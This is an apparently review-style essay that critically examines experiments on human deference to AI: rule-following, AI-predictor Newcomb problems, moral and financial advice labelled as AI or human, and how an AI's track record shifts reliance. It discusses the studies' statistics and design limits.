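### The experimenter's borrowed authority

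The participants had clearly noticed the label. They rated how far they agreed that the rule felt as if it came from a real person, and on a five-point scale the average was 3.43 for the human's rule and 2.45 for ChatGPT's. These ratings don't show whether the label affected how many people obeyed.

Both groups read the rule in the researchers' own instructions, after the words "There is a rule for this." The researchers had also written the rule. They asked ChatGPT in 100 separate chats whether it would set this rule, and it said yes in 45. In an earlier pilot, 28% of 291 Prolific users said yes to the same question. Participants may therefore have been obeying the researchers, who were running the study and paying them, whichever author the label named. Similarly, an employee who follows a scheduling program may be obeying the manager who installed it. In that case, the program's authority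 comes from the manager and would end if the manager stopped backing it.

The compliance rates fit this explanation. In earlier studies, between 58% and 65% of people typically followed a pointless rule set by the experimenter, and the rates for both groups here fall within that range. But the same rates would result if people respected rules regardless of who made them.

A third group that saw the rule with no stated author would have helped show whether naming ChatGPT or a stranger changed the rule's authority. If about 64% of that group had complied, the labels would have made little difference. If 70% had complied, both labels would have weakened the rule's authority, and if 55% had, both would have strengthened it.

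The group without a stated author in the election study can't fill this gap. In that study, 55% of people followed the rule when the label said only that a US Prolific user had chosen it, compared with 63.9% under nearly the same label in the ChatGPT study. The ChatGPT study took place later, with different participants and an on-screen button in place of the space bar. These or other differences changed compliance by nine points, more than the effect the researchers were looking for, so the comparison has to be made within one experiment.

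The coins task also may not be sensitive to who sets the rule. In the election study, 52.6% of participants followed a rule set by a supporter of their own party and 52.3% followed one set by a supporter of the opposing party, even though participants felt much less close to their opponents. If the task doesn't pick up that difference, it may not pick up a difference between a person and a chatbot either.

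In other settings, people's response to a rule can depend on who set it. In *Trump Ante Portas*, Feldhaus, Reinhardt and Sutter (2024) told supporters and opponents of Donald Trump that another participant had restricted their options in three decisions about money. One restriction forced them to take 30 cents now instead of $1 a month later. Participants could pay 10 cents to remove a restriction. In the first of two experiments, they removed 61.5% of restrictions set by someone with the opposite view of Trump and 52.3% of identical restrictions set by someone who shared their view. They also thought that political opponents were more likely to have meant harm. Once the researchers accounted for these beliefs, the rule-setter's politics no longer made a difference to how often participants removed restrictions.

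Participants in the coins task have little reason to wonder about the rule setter's motives, because nobody gains if they wait for a plus sign. Suri and colleagues suggest testing rules that help or harm the rule setter, or rules about fairness or safety, where people may care more whether a human is accountable.

The coins task shows that people will follow a pointless rule at some cost when they believe an AI chose it. This counts against a strong version of the view that people grant practical authority only to persons, but it doesn't establish that ChatGPT has practical authority of its own.

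### Other people's expectations and felt closeness

Suri and colleagues explain compliance using the CRISP framework, which Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) developed in *Why people follow rules*. Only two of the framework's motives, respect for rules and social expectations, could lead people to comply in this task. To measure these motives, Suri and colleagues asked participants after the task whether they would follow the rule if various shares of other people disapproved of breaking it. The answers could affect participants' pay.

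About 35% of the ChatGPT group and 37% of the human group said they would follow the rule however few people disapproved of breaking it, which suggests they respected the rule itself. For many others, the answer depended on how many people disapproved. In the ChatGPT group, 44% said they would comply if at most a fifth of others disapproved, and 74% if more than four-fifths did. In the human group, the figures were 44% and 80%. The difference between 74% and 80% could easily be chance, but it also leaves open a small disadvantage for the AI.

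The researchers also measured how close participants felt to the rule setter. Participants moved two circles, one for themselves and one for the rule setter, until the overlap showed how close they felt, and the overlap was scored from 1 to 11. The average was 5.7 for a fellow Prolific user and 3.9 for ChatGPT. People who felt closer to the rule setter were more likely to say they would comply in the hypothetical cases, by about two percentage points for each point on the scale. The pattern was similar for both rule setters.

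In the coins task, however, how close people felt did not clearly predict whether they followed the rule. In the ChatGPT group, 66.8% of those who felt relatively close followed it, compared with 61.7% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The larger election study found a clear difference in actual behaviour, 55.7% against 50.3%.

Neither study shows that closeness causes obedience. The researchers did not assign closeness at random, and they measured it after the task. Agreeable people might both report more closeness and follow more rules. In the election study, Suri and colleagues argue that a causal link is plausible because breaking one rule in a brief task is unlikely to change how close people feel to a group. They also cite another study with random assignment, which found that closeness increased cooperation. Their first argument makes it less likely that rule-following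 affected closeness, but a personality trait could still affect both.

Researchers assigned the labels at random, and participants felt about 1.8 points closer to a Prolific user than to ChatGPT, so comparing the labels indirectly tests whether feeling closer to the source of a rule increases compliance. If each point of closeness added two percentage points of compliance, compliance should have been about 3.5 percentage points lower when the rule was labeled as ChatGPT's. The confidence interval includes a difference that large, so the null result neither supports nor refutes the causal explanation.

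### Giving up a sure dollar

Because a prediction doesn't tell anyone what to do, researchers can use one to study authority without orders. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies, with 1,305 participants in total, that used versions of a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. In the usual version, as described in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), a wise being has prepared two boxes. Box A holds $1,000, and box B is either empty or holds $1 million. You may take both boxes or only box B. The being has put the million in box B only if it predicted that you would take only that box.

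Naito and Shirado replaced the wise being with an AI and the fortune with a few dollars. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted the participant would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. Participants knew the contents were already fixed, but not what the AI had predicted or how accurate it was.

| | AI predicted "only B" | AI predicted "both" |
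|---|---|---|
| Participant takes only B | $3 | $0 |
| Participant takes both | $4 | $1 |

One argument for taking both boxes, which philosophers call *causal* reasoning, is that the choice can no longer change the contents, so taking box A as well always adds a dollar. The rival argument, called *evidential* reasoning, favors taking only box B because the choice is a clue to what the AI predicted. If the AI predicts accurately, people who take only box B will usually find $3 in it, and people who take both will usually find it empty.

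In the first study, with 200 people, 41% took only box B when an AI had supposedly made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random picker wheel had decided the contents. In the second study, with 601 people, the figures were 45% with an AI and 15.3% with a random generator. Some participants in the second study first chatted with GPT-4.1, which the researchers had instructed to build a psychological profile, make people feel "understood" and "predicted", and finish by saying that it knew what they would do next. The chat made no clear difference, as 42% of those participants took only box B, so the word "AI" alone seems to have been enough to make more people choose that option.

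The AI did not predict anything. In the first study, the program always put $3 in box B, so everyone who did not take box A missed out on a dollar.

Naito and Shirado write that over 40% of participants treated the AI as a "predictive authority". That figure is the share who took only box B, but some people do this even when a random device fills the box, so the difference between the groups is a better measure of the AI's effect. That difference was 15 percentage points in the first study and between 27 and 30 in the second.

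### How accurate would the AI have to be?

Whether evidential reasoning favours taking only box B depends on how accurate the AI is. Write p for the probability that its prediction matches the person's choice. On evidential reasoning, someone who takes only box B can expect 3p dollars. Someone who takes both can expect the sure dollar, plus $3 if the AI was wrong, which comes to 1 + 3(1 − p). Taking only box B is better when

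3p > 4 − 3p,

that is, when p is more than 2/3. With S dollars in box A and a possible L dollars in box B, the general threshold is (L + S)/2L. In the usual version, with $1,000 and $1 million, the threshold is 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss would be good enough. The small prizes in this experiment demand a much better predictor.

After choosing but before seeing the result, participants in the second study estimated how often the AI would correctly predict their choice. Their average estimate was 62.1% without the chat and 62.9% with it. At 62% accuracy, taking only box B is worth $1.86 on average and taking both is worth $2.14. So even on evidential reasoning, a person with the average belief should have taken both boxes.

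The average estimate was 62%, but many people could still have given estimates above two-thirds. If evidential reasoning explained people's choices, however, those who took only box B should have given higher estimates than those who took both. Naito and Shirado found no clear difference between the two groups' estimates.

Naito and Shirado conclude that a second factor must also influence people's choices. They call it internal coherence, the degree to which people expect their eventual choice to match the one they anticipate making. If a person thinks that the AI foresaw the anticipated choice, and that they will stick to it, then the choice and the contents of box B seem linked. The researchers estimated internal coherence by fitting a statistical model to the choices, rather than measuring it directly. The estimate was higher for the AI groups (0.68) than for the random groups (0.44),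 but the probability under the model that it was truly higher was only 82.6%, which they acknowledge is not decisive evidence.

The accuracy estimates do show a modest form of epistemic authority. Participants correctly expected the random generator to match their choice about half the time, but they expected an AI they knew nothing about to do better. Taking only box B wasn't deference in the usual sense, because participants did not know the AI's prediction and so could not follow it.

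### Other reasons to take one box

Some participants seem to have treated the AI as an opponent. One explained, "I tried to do the opposite that the AI could predict." Another expected the AI to predict a risk-averse choice, so they left the safe dollar behind to do something unexpected. But if the AI had predicted that they would play safe and take both boxes, box B would have been empty and they would have received nothing. These participants had passed a comprehension check but apparently still misunderstood how the payoffs worked.

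Others may have seen box B as a gamble, and people who said they liked taking risks did choose it alone more often. Small stakes would make it easier to gamble. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) raises small stakes as an objection to a 1992 experiment by Shafir and Tversky, in which 65% of participants took one box. With about a dollar at stake, people may not have cared mainly about the money. Small stakes alone don't explain why the AI groups differed from the random groups, but they let people act on curiosity about what an AI can do, or on the wish to outwit it, while risking little money.

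The effect also occurs with predictions from human experts. In the third study, 303 people read three imaginary situations, each with no predictor, a human expert or an AI. In one, a company had already decided whether to offer them a job, based on a prediction of whether they would interview elsewhere. Declining another company's interview was equivalent to leaving box A behind. Across the three situations, people made this kind of choice 10.6% of the time without a prediction, 26.7% with an AI's prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's.

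In the interview case, participants could also infer that the employer wanted loyalty, since it rejected candidates who looked elsewhere. Some might have declined the second interview to please it. The version without a predictor gave no such hint. Some participants also objected to the use of AI in hiring, and one wrote that they would not want to work for a company that used it. That objection is a reason to take the second interview regardless of how well an AI predicts. Either motive could contribute to the gap between the human expert and the AI.

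### When the predictions go wrong

In the fourth study, 201 people played the two-box game five times and saw the prediction and the result after each round. For half of them the AI always predicted "only B", and for the rest it always predicted "both", so box B was always empty. In this second group, the share of people who took only box B fell over the rounds but was still 30.6% in the last one. Naito and Shirado compare this with the 15.3% who took only box B with the random generator in the second study, and conclude that the AI's influence persisted through five consecutive failures.

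Most participants had not seen a run of failures like that. They had feedback on only four rounds before the fifth choice, and the AI's prediction of "both" was wrong only when a participant took box B alone. The 30.6% therefore includes people who had seen the AI predict correctly several times. The comparison group had played once, in a different study. No group played five rounds with a random device, and some people might keep choosing box B alone in the hope that it will eventually pay, whether an AI or a random device fills it.

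Naito and Shirado also describe the AI's predictions as self-fulfilling. Across both groups, the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last, although the program never changed its answer. The rise came mainly from people who had found box B empty and started taking the dollar as well. They could have learned to do this from the empty box alone, without giving the prediction any authority. Their average estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58%.

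## Are people moved by who is speaking or by the reasons given?

The experiments with coins and boxes left out arguments, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually gets a recommendation with reasons. If they then change their mind, either the chatbot's authority or its reasons could be the cause. To separate the two, researchers use a *crossed design*, in which each source label appears on each version of the text. If people follow the same text more often when they think an expert wrote it, the difference measures the expert's authority. Researchers measure the effect of the content by comparing how often people follow different texts under the same label.

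Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) applied this design to a moral dilemma in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, which a journal published in 2026 as *Justification optional*. In the dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. The researchers asked 1,269 people whether pushing would be right, after each had read advice written by ChatGPT. The advice either favoured or opposed pushing, came with or without an argument, and was attributed to either ChatGPT or "a moral advisor".

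| Source label | Argument? | Approved of pushing after advice to push | Approved of pushing after advice not to | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The advice had a large effect in every row. Krügel and colleagues found no significant difference between the two sources, or between advice with and without an argument. However, they tested advice to push and advice not to push separately, which makes a difference in influence harder to detect. The last column averages 58 points for the moral advisor and 48.5 for ChatGPT, and a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0 to 19 points, so the moral advisor may have had somewhat more influence. The result for arguments is firmer. The average is 50 points with an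 argument and 56.5 without, and the rough interval suggests that arguments added at most about 3 points.

Krügel and colleagues analysed only the people who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. This can undo some of the benefit of random assignment, because people who remember advice from a chatbot may differ from those who remember advice from a person. The exclusions left 681 people who had read advice to push and 588 who had read advice not to. If the groups started out equal in size, chance would rarely produce such an imbalance.

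### The same text under different names

Landes and colleagues used everyday dilemmas rather than ones few people will ever face, such as whether to push someone off a bridge. In one, you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, but then discover you could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences for the selfish option and four for the generous one. In the first study, 189 people in the UK read six dilemmas with advice supposedly from either ChatGPT or "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". They then marked on a 100-point slider what should be done.

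People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice. They rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 versus 51.1 out of 100), and as more trustworthy when the advice was generous. But his name did not clearly make the advice more influential.

Landes and colleagues' study is too small to support their conclusion that the two advisers were equally persuasive. They estimated that the advisers' effects differed by 2.14 points, with a t-value of 0.39, which implies a standard error of about 5.5 points and a 95% interval from roughly −13 to +9. If one adviser's effect was 13 points, the other's could have been from about 4 to 26. The study would easily have missed a difference as large as the philosopher being half or twice as influential as ChatGPT.

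*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) offers a much more precise comparison. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Their support for the policy, which they rated from 0 to 100 before and after reading, rose by 9.74 points on average.

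Support rose 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human label, with a 95% interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with an interval from −1.73 to +1.96. The AI label could therefore have reduced the message's effect of about 10 points by up to about 3 points, but probably no more. No group read an unrelated text, so part of the 9.74-point rise could be drift, but that would affect all three groups equally.

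Most participants believed the label they saw, including 94.6% of those told the author was an AI and 89.3% of those told it was a human. Older people reacted more negatively than others to the AI label relative to the human one. Gallegos and colleagues point out that their messages were factual and logical, and that such arguments may be credible whoever makes them. A label might matter more on a personal story, which is much less persuasive if nobody lived through it.

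In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisers in four studies of moral decisions. By contrast, the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes work by Ji and Zhang in which labeling corrections of health misinformation "AI-written" made them less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for this.

### What the word "AI" tells people

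An experimenter who replaces "a philosopher" with "ChatGPT" changes several of the reader's beliefs at once. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) discuss this general problem in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. Researchers who vary one detail of a scenario usually assume *information equivalence*, which means that the change does not affect people's beliefs about the rest of the scenario. This assumption often fails. For example, if researchers describe an imaginary country as "a democracy", people also change their beliefs about where it is. Those beliefs about location could then cause an apparent effect of democracy on their answers.

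Frederick Shields differed from ChatGPT both in being human and in having a doctorate in a relevant subject. The label "AI" may also lead people to believe that the author knows more facts, has nothing to gain, put no effort into the answer, or has no experience of human relationships. Some of these beliefs should increase an adviser's influence and others reduce it. Suppose the AI label lowers a message's influence by 5 points because people think a machine lacks moral experience, and raises it by 5 points because they think a machine is neutral. The experiment would show no effect of the label, although both beliefs mattered.

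A legislator who wants to know what would happen if AI-written messages had to be labelled needs the combined effect of all these beliefs, which Gallegos and colleagues estimate by comparing labelled messages with unlabelled ones. But a psychologist who wants to know whether people defer to a machine because it is a machine has to hold the other beliefs constant.

One remedy is to tell participants the background details, for instance that both advisers have answered 80% of similar questions correctly and that neither earns anything from the decision. Gallegos and colleagues did this to a small extent by calling both authors experts. According to Dafoe and colleagues, such details even out beliefs about what they mention and anything closely related, but not about the rest.

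Another remedy is to build chance into the story. Participants might read that a helpline draws lots to decide whether a person or an AI answers each call. An answer from the AI then no longer suggests that the helpline considered the question trivial. Dafoe and colleagues think this method can also balance other background beliefs across conditions, though it introduces complications. A lottery explains how the AI came to answer the call, but it doesn't change what people think an AI is like.

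Researchers can also vary what participants believe about the adviser. They could describe both the AI and the human as expert or inexpert, and as neutral or paid, and see which description changes people's answers. If they don't, they can at least ask participants what they assumed. Landes and colleagues asked about trustworthiness and reliability, and Krügel and colleagues asked about moral authority, but neither group asked how neutral the adviser seemed or how much effort it had made.

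### Interpretive dance and fortune-telling squirrels

In their second study, Landes and colleagues kept the label the same and changed what people knew about the adviser. They asked 490 people in the UK to answer a dilemma and then try out an experimental chatbot called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o with hidden instructions. It gave useful advice to half the participants and nonsense to the other half. When one participant in the second group asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, AdviceAI recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants rated the quality of the useful version at 38.0 and the absurd version at −33.4, on a scale from −50 to 50.

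All participants then returned to their original dilemma, read sensible-looking advice that supposedly came from AdviceAI, and answered again. Selfish and generous advice pushed people's answers 23.8 points apart when AdviceAI had been useful and 29.1 points apart when it had been absurd. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 5 points less influence for the absurd adviser to 15 points more. This null result is more informative than the first study's because it makes a large loss of influence unlikely.

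Participants may have judged AdviceAI by its latest answer. After reading the sensible advice, those who had seen the nonsense raised their rating of its quality from −33.4 to 0.6. They also knew they were testing an experimental system, which people might expect to be erratic. They had seen only bad advice, with no correct answers revealed, so the result may not apply to an adviser that people have seen get facts wrong.

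If the adviser's past made no difference, something in the advice itself must have persuaded people. It could have been the reasons, or merely the fact that AdviceAI recommended an option. To find out which, Landes and colleagues ran a third study with 663 people and a chatbot that was useful throughout. This time it always recommended the selfish option, in one of three ways:

- with good reasons, in the same text as before;
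- with no reasons, only a recommendation and a restatement of the dilemma to make the text equally long;
- with absurd reasons, for example that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200, or that fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price.

After the bare recommendation, answers shifted 6.9 points towards the selfish option. Good reasons did not produce a significantly larger shift. Absurd reasons moved answers 6.9 points in the generous direction. Landes and colleagues infer that people check whether each piece of advice "seems good enough" and, if they notice nothing obviously wrong, follow it because the chatbot recommended it.

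### Did people defer?

This explanation fits the results, but the evidence that reasons added nothing is weaker than it appears. The published averages imply that advice with good reasons shifted answers by about 10 points, and advice without reasons shifted them by about 7. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −1 to +7 points, so good reasons could have doubled the effect of the advice.

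The third study also had no group that answered twice without advice, and results from the second study hint that answers drifted. There, the useful chatbot's selfish advice moved answers by 17.6 points, while its generous advice moved them only 6.2 points the other way. The selfish text may have been stronger, or people may have had less room to become more generous, since most dilemmas of this kind get generous answers at first. But if both texts were equally strong and there was room to move either way, answers must have drifted about 6 points towards selfishness regardless of the advice. The same calculation for the absurd chatbot gives about 3 points. A drift of 3 to 6 points would account for much of the 6.9-point shift that Landes and colleagues attribute to deference.

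Drift can't explain the gap of nearly 14 points between the bare recommendation and the absurd reasons, because participants were randomly assigned to read one or the other. So the content of advice matters, at least when it is absurd. Landes and colleagues had not predicted that absurd reasons would push people the other way, so that finding needs another test.

The version without reasons was also not quite free of them, because the restatement reminded participants of the main reason to break the promise to the uncle, the extra $100. Some may have thought it over and persuaded themselves to break the promise. Explicit reasons are more likely to make a difference when the adviser knows something the listener doesn't, as a doctor often does.

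"Deference" may also be the wrong word, since people's answers in these studies did not clearly depend on whether the source was a philosopher, ChatGPT or another chatbot. Landes and colleagues can reply that people defer to almost any adviser whose advice seems sensible. But a suggestion might also work without any trust in its source, by drawing attention to an option or making a selfish choice feel more acceptable. Few people would call it deference if a coin toss had the same effect as AdviceAI.

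Krügel and colleagues offer another explanation for why bare advice works. They think people find a moral dilemma unpleasant, welcome any advice that gets them out of it, and justify their choice afterwards. Their evidence is how people who followed the advice rated it and its source on a scale from 0 to 6. Those who followed argued advice from ChatGPT rated its moral authority lower than those who followed the same advice from a moral advisor rated the advisor's (2.79 against 3.19), but they found the advice more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). Krügel and colleagues suggest that people who could not justify their choice by ChatGPT's authority persuaded themselves that its argument was good.

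The same ratings could arise without any such self-deception. If people follow a moral advisor partly out of respect, but follow ChatGPT only when they find its argument good, then ChatGPT's followers will rate the argument more highly. Random assignment makes the whole groups comparable, but not the followers within them, so it doesn't rule this out. Among all participants, the difference in plausibility ratings was much smaller (3.95 against 3.76).

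### An experiment in which justification seemed to matter

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, appear to have found the opposite about reasons. They adapted Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments, in which a participant answers after hearing several other people give the same wrong answer. Their 165 participants, in Russia, judged 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. A control group answered without outside influence. Some participants joined a video call with six actors, who all gave the same answers. Others heard a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI, but was actually recordings played by an assistant. Some of these participants heard only the voice's answers, while the rest also heard one or two sentences of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the actors or the voice gave answers that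 most people would reject.

Venerina and colleagues measured conformity as the average distance between participants' answers and a set of reference answers, so a lower score is supposed to mean more conformity. The average was 1.23 when the AI justified its answers, 1.56 when it didn't, and 1.12 with the human majority. With about 40 people in each group, the 0.33-point difference between the two AI groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

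The meaning of this difference is less clear, because the paper's description of the scoring is ambiguous. Venerina and colleagues write that the reference answers came from the control group, but also that they scripted the AI's answers to oppose the control group's. If both statements are literally true, a low score means that people stayed close to what they would have said anyway, and the AI had less influence when it gave reasons. The researchers may instead have measured the distance from the scripted answers, which would mean the AI had more influence when it gave reasons. The interviews fit that second reading, because participants who had heard justifications described the AI as a useful guide, while those who had heard only answers tended to dismiss it.

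If justification did increase conformity, the finding may be compatible with Landes and colleagues' finding. A voice that repeatedly gives shocking answers without explanation sounds broken, and one participant said the AI had not been fully trained yet. A sentence about ethical principles may have reassured people that the system was working, whether or not they found the principle convincing. The justified answers were also longer, and no group heard answers padded to the same length with filler.

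This doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because Krügel and colleagues' advice to push a man off a bridge was shocking too, and it worked at least as well without an argument as with one. Their participants read one piece of advice on a screen, whereas Venerina and colleagues' participants heard a dozen objectionable answers and had to reply aloud. No experiment has yet shown which of these differences matters.

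Venerina and colleagues also conclude that an AI that gives reasons influences people about as much as a human majority. But they compared one AI voice that gave reasons with six people who gave none, so the two conditions differed in the number of advisers and what they said, as well as in whether the advice came from an AI or humans. In the human group, 56% of the answers participants spoke aloud differed from those they wrote privately, compared with 2.6% when the AI justified its answers. The human majority seems mainly to have changed what people were willing to say in front of others.

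### When people can argue back

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and his colleague Jung in which participants could argue back instead of only reading advice. They discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant. In both cases, an LLM wrote the replies and tried to talk them out of their initial view. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

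Tomaino attributes this to a belief about AI that has little to do with its expertise. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said its position was fixed in advance or that it couldn't really hold an opinion. People who think they can't change an opponent's mind have little reason to argue, so they get less practice at defending their own view. The AI label can therefore make someone easier to persuade without giving the AI any authority.

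This could explain why the label made little difference with written messages but mattered in conversation. However, the crossed design is less able to separate the effect of the label from that of the text in a conversation, because the replies depend on what the participant writes. If people raise fewer objections when told they are talking to an AI, the LLM has fewer to answer, and the two groups read different texts. The experiment still measures the label's total effect, but not its effect when the text is identical.

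It is also uncertain whether arguing less made people easier to persuade, because someone who is already changing their mind has fewer objections to raise. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of the participants to object to every reply. If Tomaino's explanation is right, the difference in persuasion between the labels should be smaller in that half.

The AI label doesn't help in every conversation. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* also describes a study by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with an LLM. Their belief in the theories fell more when they thought they were talking to a human. People may care more about who they are talking to when they discuss a conspiracy than when they discuss exercise.

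### Advice from a bank's chatbot

Moral dilemmas and matters of taste have no agreed answers, so experimenters can't say whether the advice made people's choices better or worse. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave people a choice with a right answer. Participants decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, and then chose between two funds that followed the same imaginary stock index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value. Someone who invests x units per period ends up with an amount proportional to

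(x − 2) × 0.91 with fund A, and (x − 6) × 0.97 with fund B.

The index multiplies both amounts by the same number, so the fund with the larger amount is better whatever the market does. Economists call the other fund *dominated*. Fund A is better for anyone who invests 66 units or less, and fund B is better for anyone who invests more. At 100 units, for example, the amounts are 89.18 for fund A and 91.18 for fund B.

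Most participants could consult an adviser before choosing a fund. The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot, which was based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, to promote a fund they had picked at random. Human advisers earned a bonus if the investor chose the fund they had been assigned to promote. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the dominated one |
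|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without training | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The two chatbots were nearly identical, but investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, who played the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on their choice. Greubel and colleagues expected this disclosure to make them sceptical. When the chatbot promoted the dominated fund, the disclosure increased the share who chose the better fund by only 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to +9. The disclosure was vague, as investors did not know how large the bonus was or which fund would trigger it. Information equivalence may also have failed if investors assumed that a bank's chatbot knows more about funds than an ordinary one, which could have cancelled out their suspicion of its motives.

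The chatbot was more influential than the untrained human advisers in both directions, and the gap was smaller when the human advisers were people who said they worked as financial advisers. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because the humans wrote their own messages. Greubel and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to rate the persuasiveness of each conversation from 1 to 9 without telling it who the adviser was. The AI's advice averaged 6.22 and the humans' 4.73, and accounting for this score reduced the AI's advantage from 12.2 points to 2.2. But the model was rating its own writing against other people's. The advantage also rose again to 6.3 points when the researchers accounted for features of the language as well. They ran the groups on different days instead of randomly assigning people to advisers, so differences between the participants could have contributed to the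 results. The main results held when the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as financial literacy.

Among investors for whom fund B was better, 87.7% chose it without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted fund A. Many who chose fund B without advice may have just picked the lower percentage fee, without knowing why the fund was better. The chatbots nearly always talked about fees, and investors could have checked their claims with a few lines of arithmetic. Those who switched may have found a misleading argument convincing, or may have trusted the chatbot to have done the sums. Testing a group that received only the chatbot's recommendation would help show how many investors needed an argument to switch.

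## Does an AI lose influence when it is wrong?

Researchers can test whether participants defer blindly to an AI by giving them advisers with different track records, as long as they have some way of finding out about the errors. People who follow an AI because it is usually right should follow it less after learning that it is often wrong, whereas its errors should make little difference to people who defer blindly.

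Jones and colleagues ran four experiments of this kind. Their 30 questions were hard, and participants got only about half right at first. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (the answer is forwards). In the first experiment, 123 psychology students each discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. On the first four, it argued for the correct answer every time in one group, half the time in another and never in the third. In every group, it agreed with the student on two of these four questions and disagreed on the other two. Students saw the correct answer after each conversation.

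On the fifth question, the AI always argued against the student's answer. Students switched to its answer 95% of the time if it had been right on all four earlier questions, 80% if it had been right on two, and 61% if it had been wrong on all four. The 61% is weaker evidence of blind deference than it appears, because the researchers had picked a fifth question that the student was unsure about, and they estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. A second experiment, with 128 students, left out the correct answers, and the three figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

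### With and without feedback

In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly chose which of 420 students would see the correct answers. They also made it much harder for the AI to persuade students on the fifth question. It was now one that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Some students saw only a hint, which read "The correct answer is" followed by the AI's choice. The table shows how many students switched to the wrong answer.

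| Form of advice | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, correct answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, correct answers not shown | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, correct answers shown | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, correct answers not shown | 19% | 16% |

The AI's record made a large difference when students saw the correct answers. When they didn't, the AI that had always been wrong did slightly better, but the gap could easily be due to chance. With about 50 students in each group, a rough 95% interval runs from a 10-point advantage for the reliable AI to a 30-point advantage for the unreliable one.

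The 67% who followed the reliable AI gave up a correct answer, but they had good reason to. By design, they had been wrong on two of the first four questions despite being very sure of themselves. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Suppose that a student's confident answers are right 55% of the time, and that an AI with four correct answers out of four has a 5/6 chance of being right again. If their errors are unrelated and they disagree, the AI is right with probability

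(0.45 × 5/6) / (0.45 × 5/6 + 0.55 × 1/6) ≈ 0.80.

The figure is about 0.14 for an AI that has been wrong four times and has a 1/6 chance of being right. Under a rational benchmark like Guo and colleagues', every student should have followed the reliable AI and none should have followed the unreliable one. The students' choices shifted much of the way towards that pattern.

The groups without feedback are weaker evidence of blind deference than they seem. Both AIs had agreed with each student twice and disagreed twice, so students could tell them apart only by the quality of their arguments. They did so to some extent. When the AI disagreed with them on the first four questions, it won them over 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% of the time if it wasn't. Yet students who had heard only false arguments were no less likely to follow the AI on the fifth question. Jones and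 colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

### Does reliance start high?

Jones and colleagues concluded that people rely heavily on an AI at first and less as they see evidence of its errors. They had expected people to be wary of the AI until it proved accurate. In their fourth experiment, with 386 American adults recruited online, participants who disagreed with the AI on the first question adopted its answer 83% of the time. After the AI had given four correct answers, the figure was 90%, which is not a clear increase. In the first experiment, the rate at which participants who disagreed with an always-wrong AI adopted its answer fell from 56% to 35% over the first four questions.

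There is good evidence that reliance falls, but it is less certain that reliance doesn't grow. A rate of 83% leaves little room for growth. That rate also came mostly from conversations in which the AI was defending the truth, while on the last question it did so only about half the time. In a fairer comparison that the researchers made afterwards, a good record raised the rate from 74% to 90%, although this result depended on the choice of baseline.

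In the third experiment, students who got no feedback switched answers after 44% of conversations, whatever the AI's record. Feedback raised this to 67% when the AI's record was perfect and lowered it to 21% when the record was terrible, a change of 23 percentage points in each case. Some of the increase may have come from students discovering their own mistakes, but an AI can apparently gain more influence over people who start out confident in their own answer.

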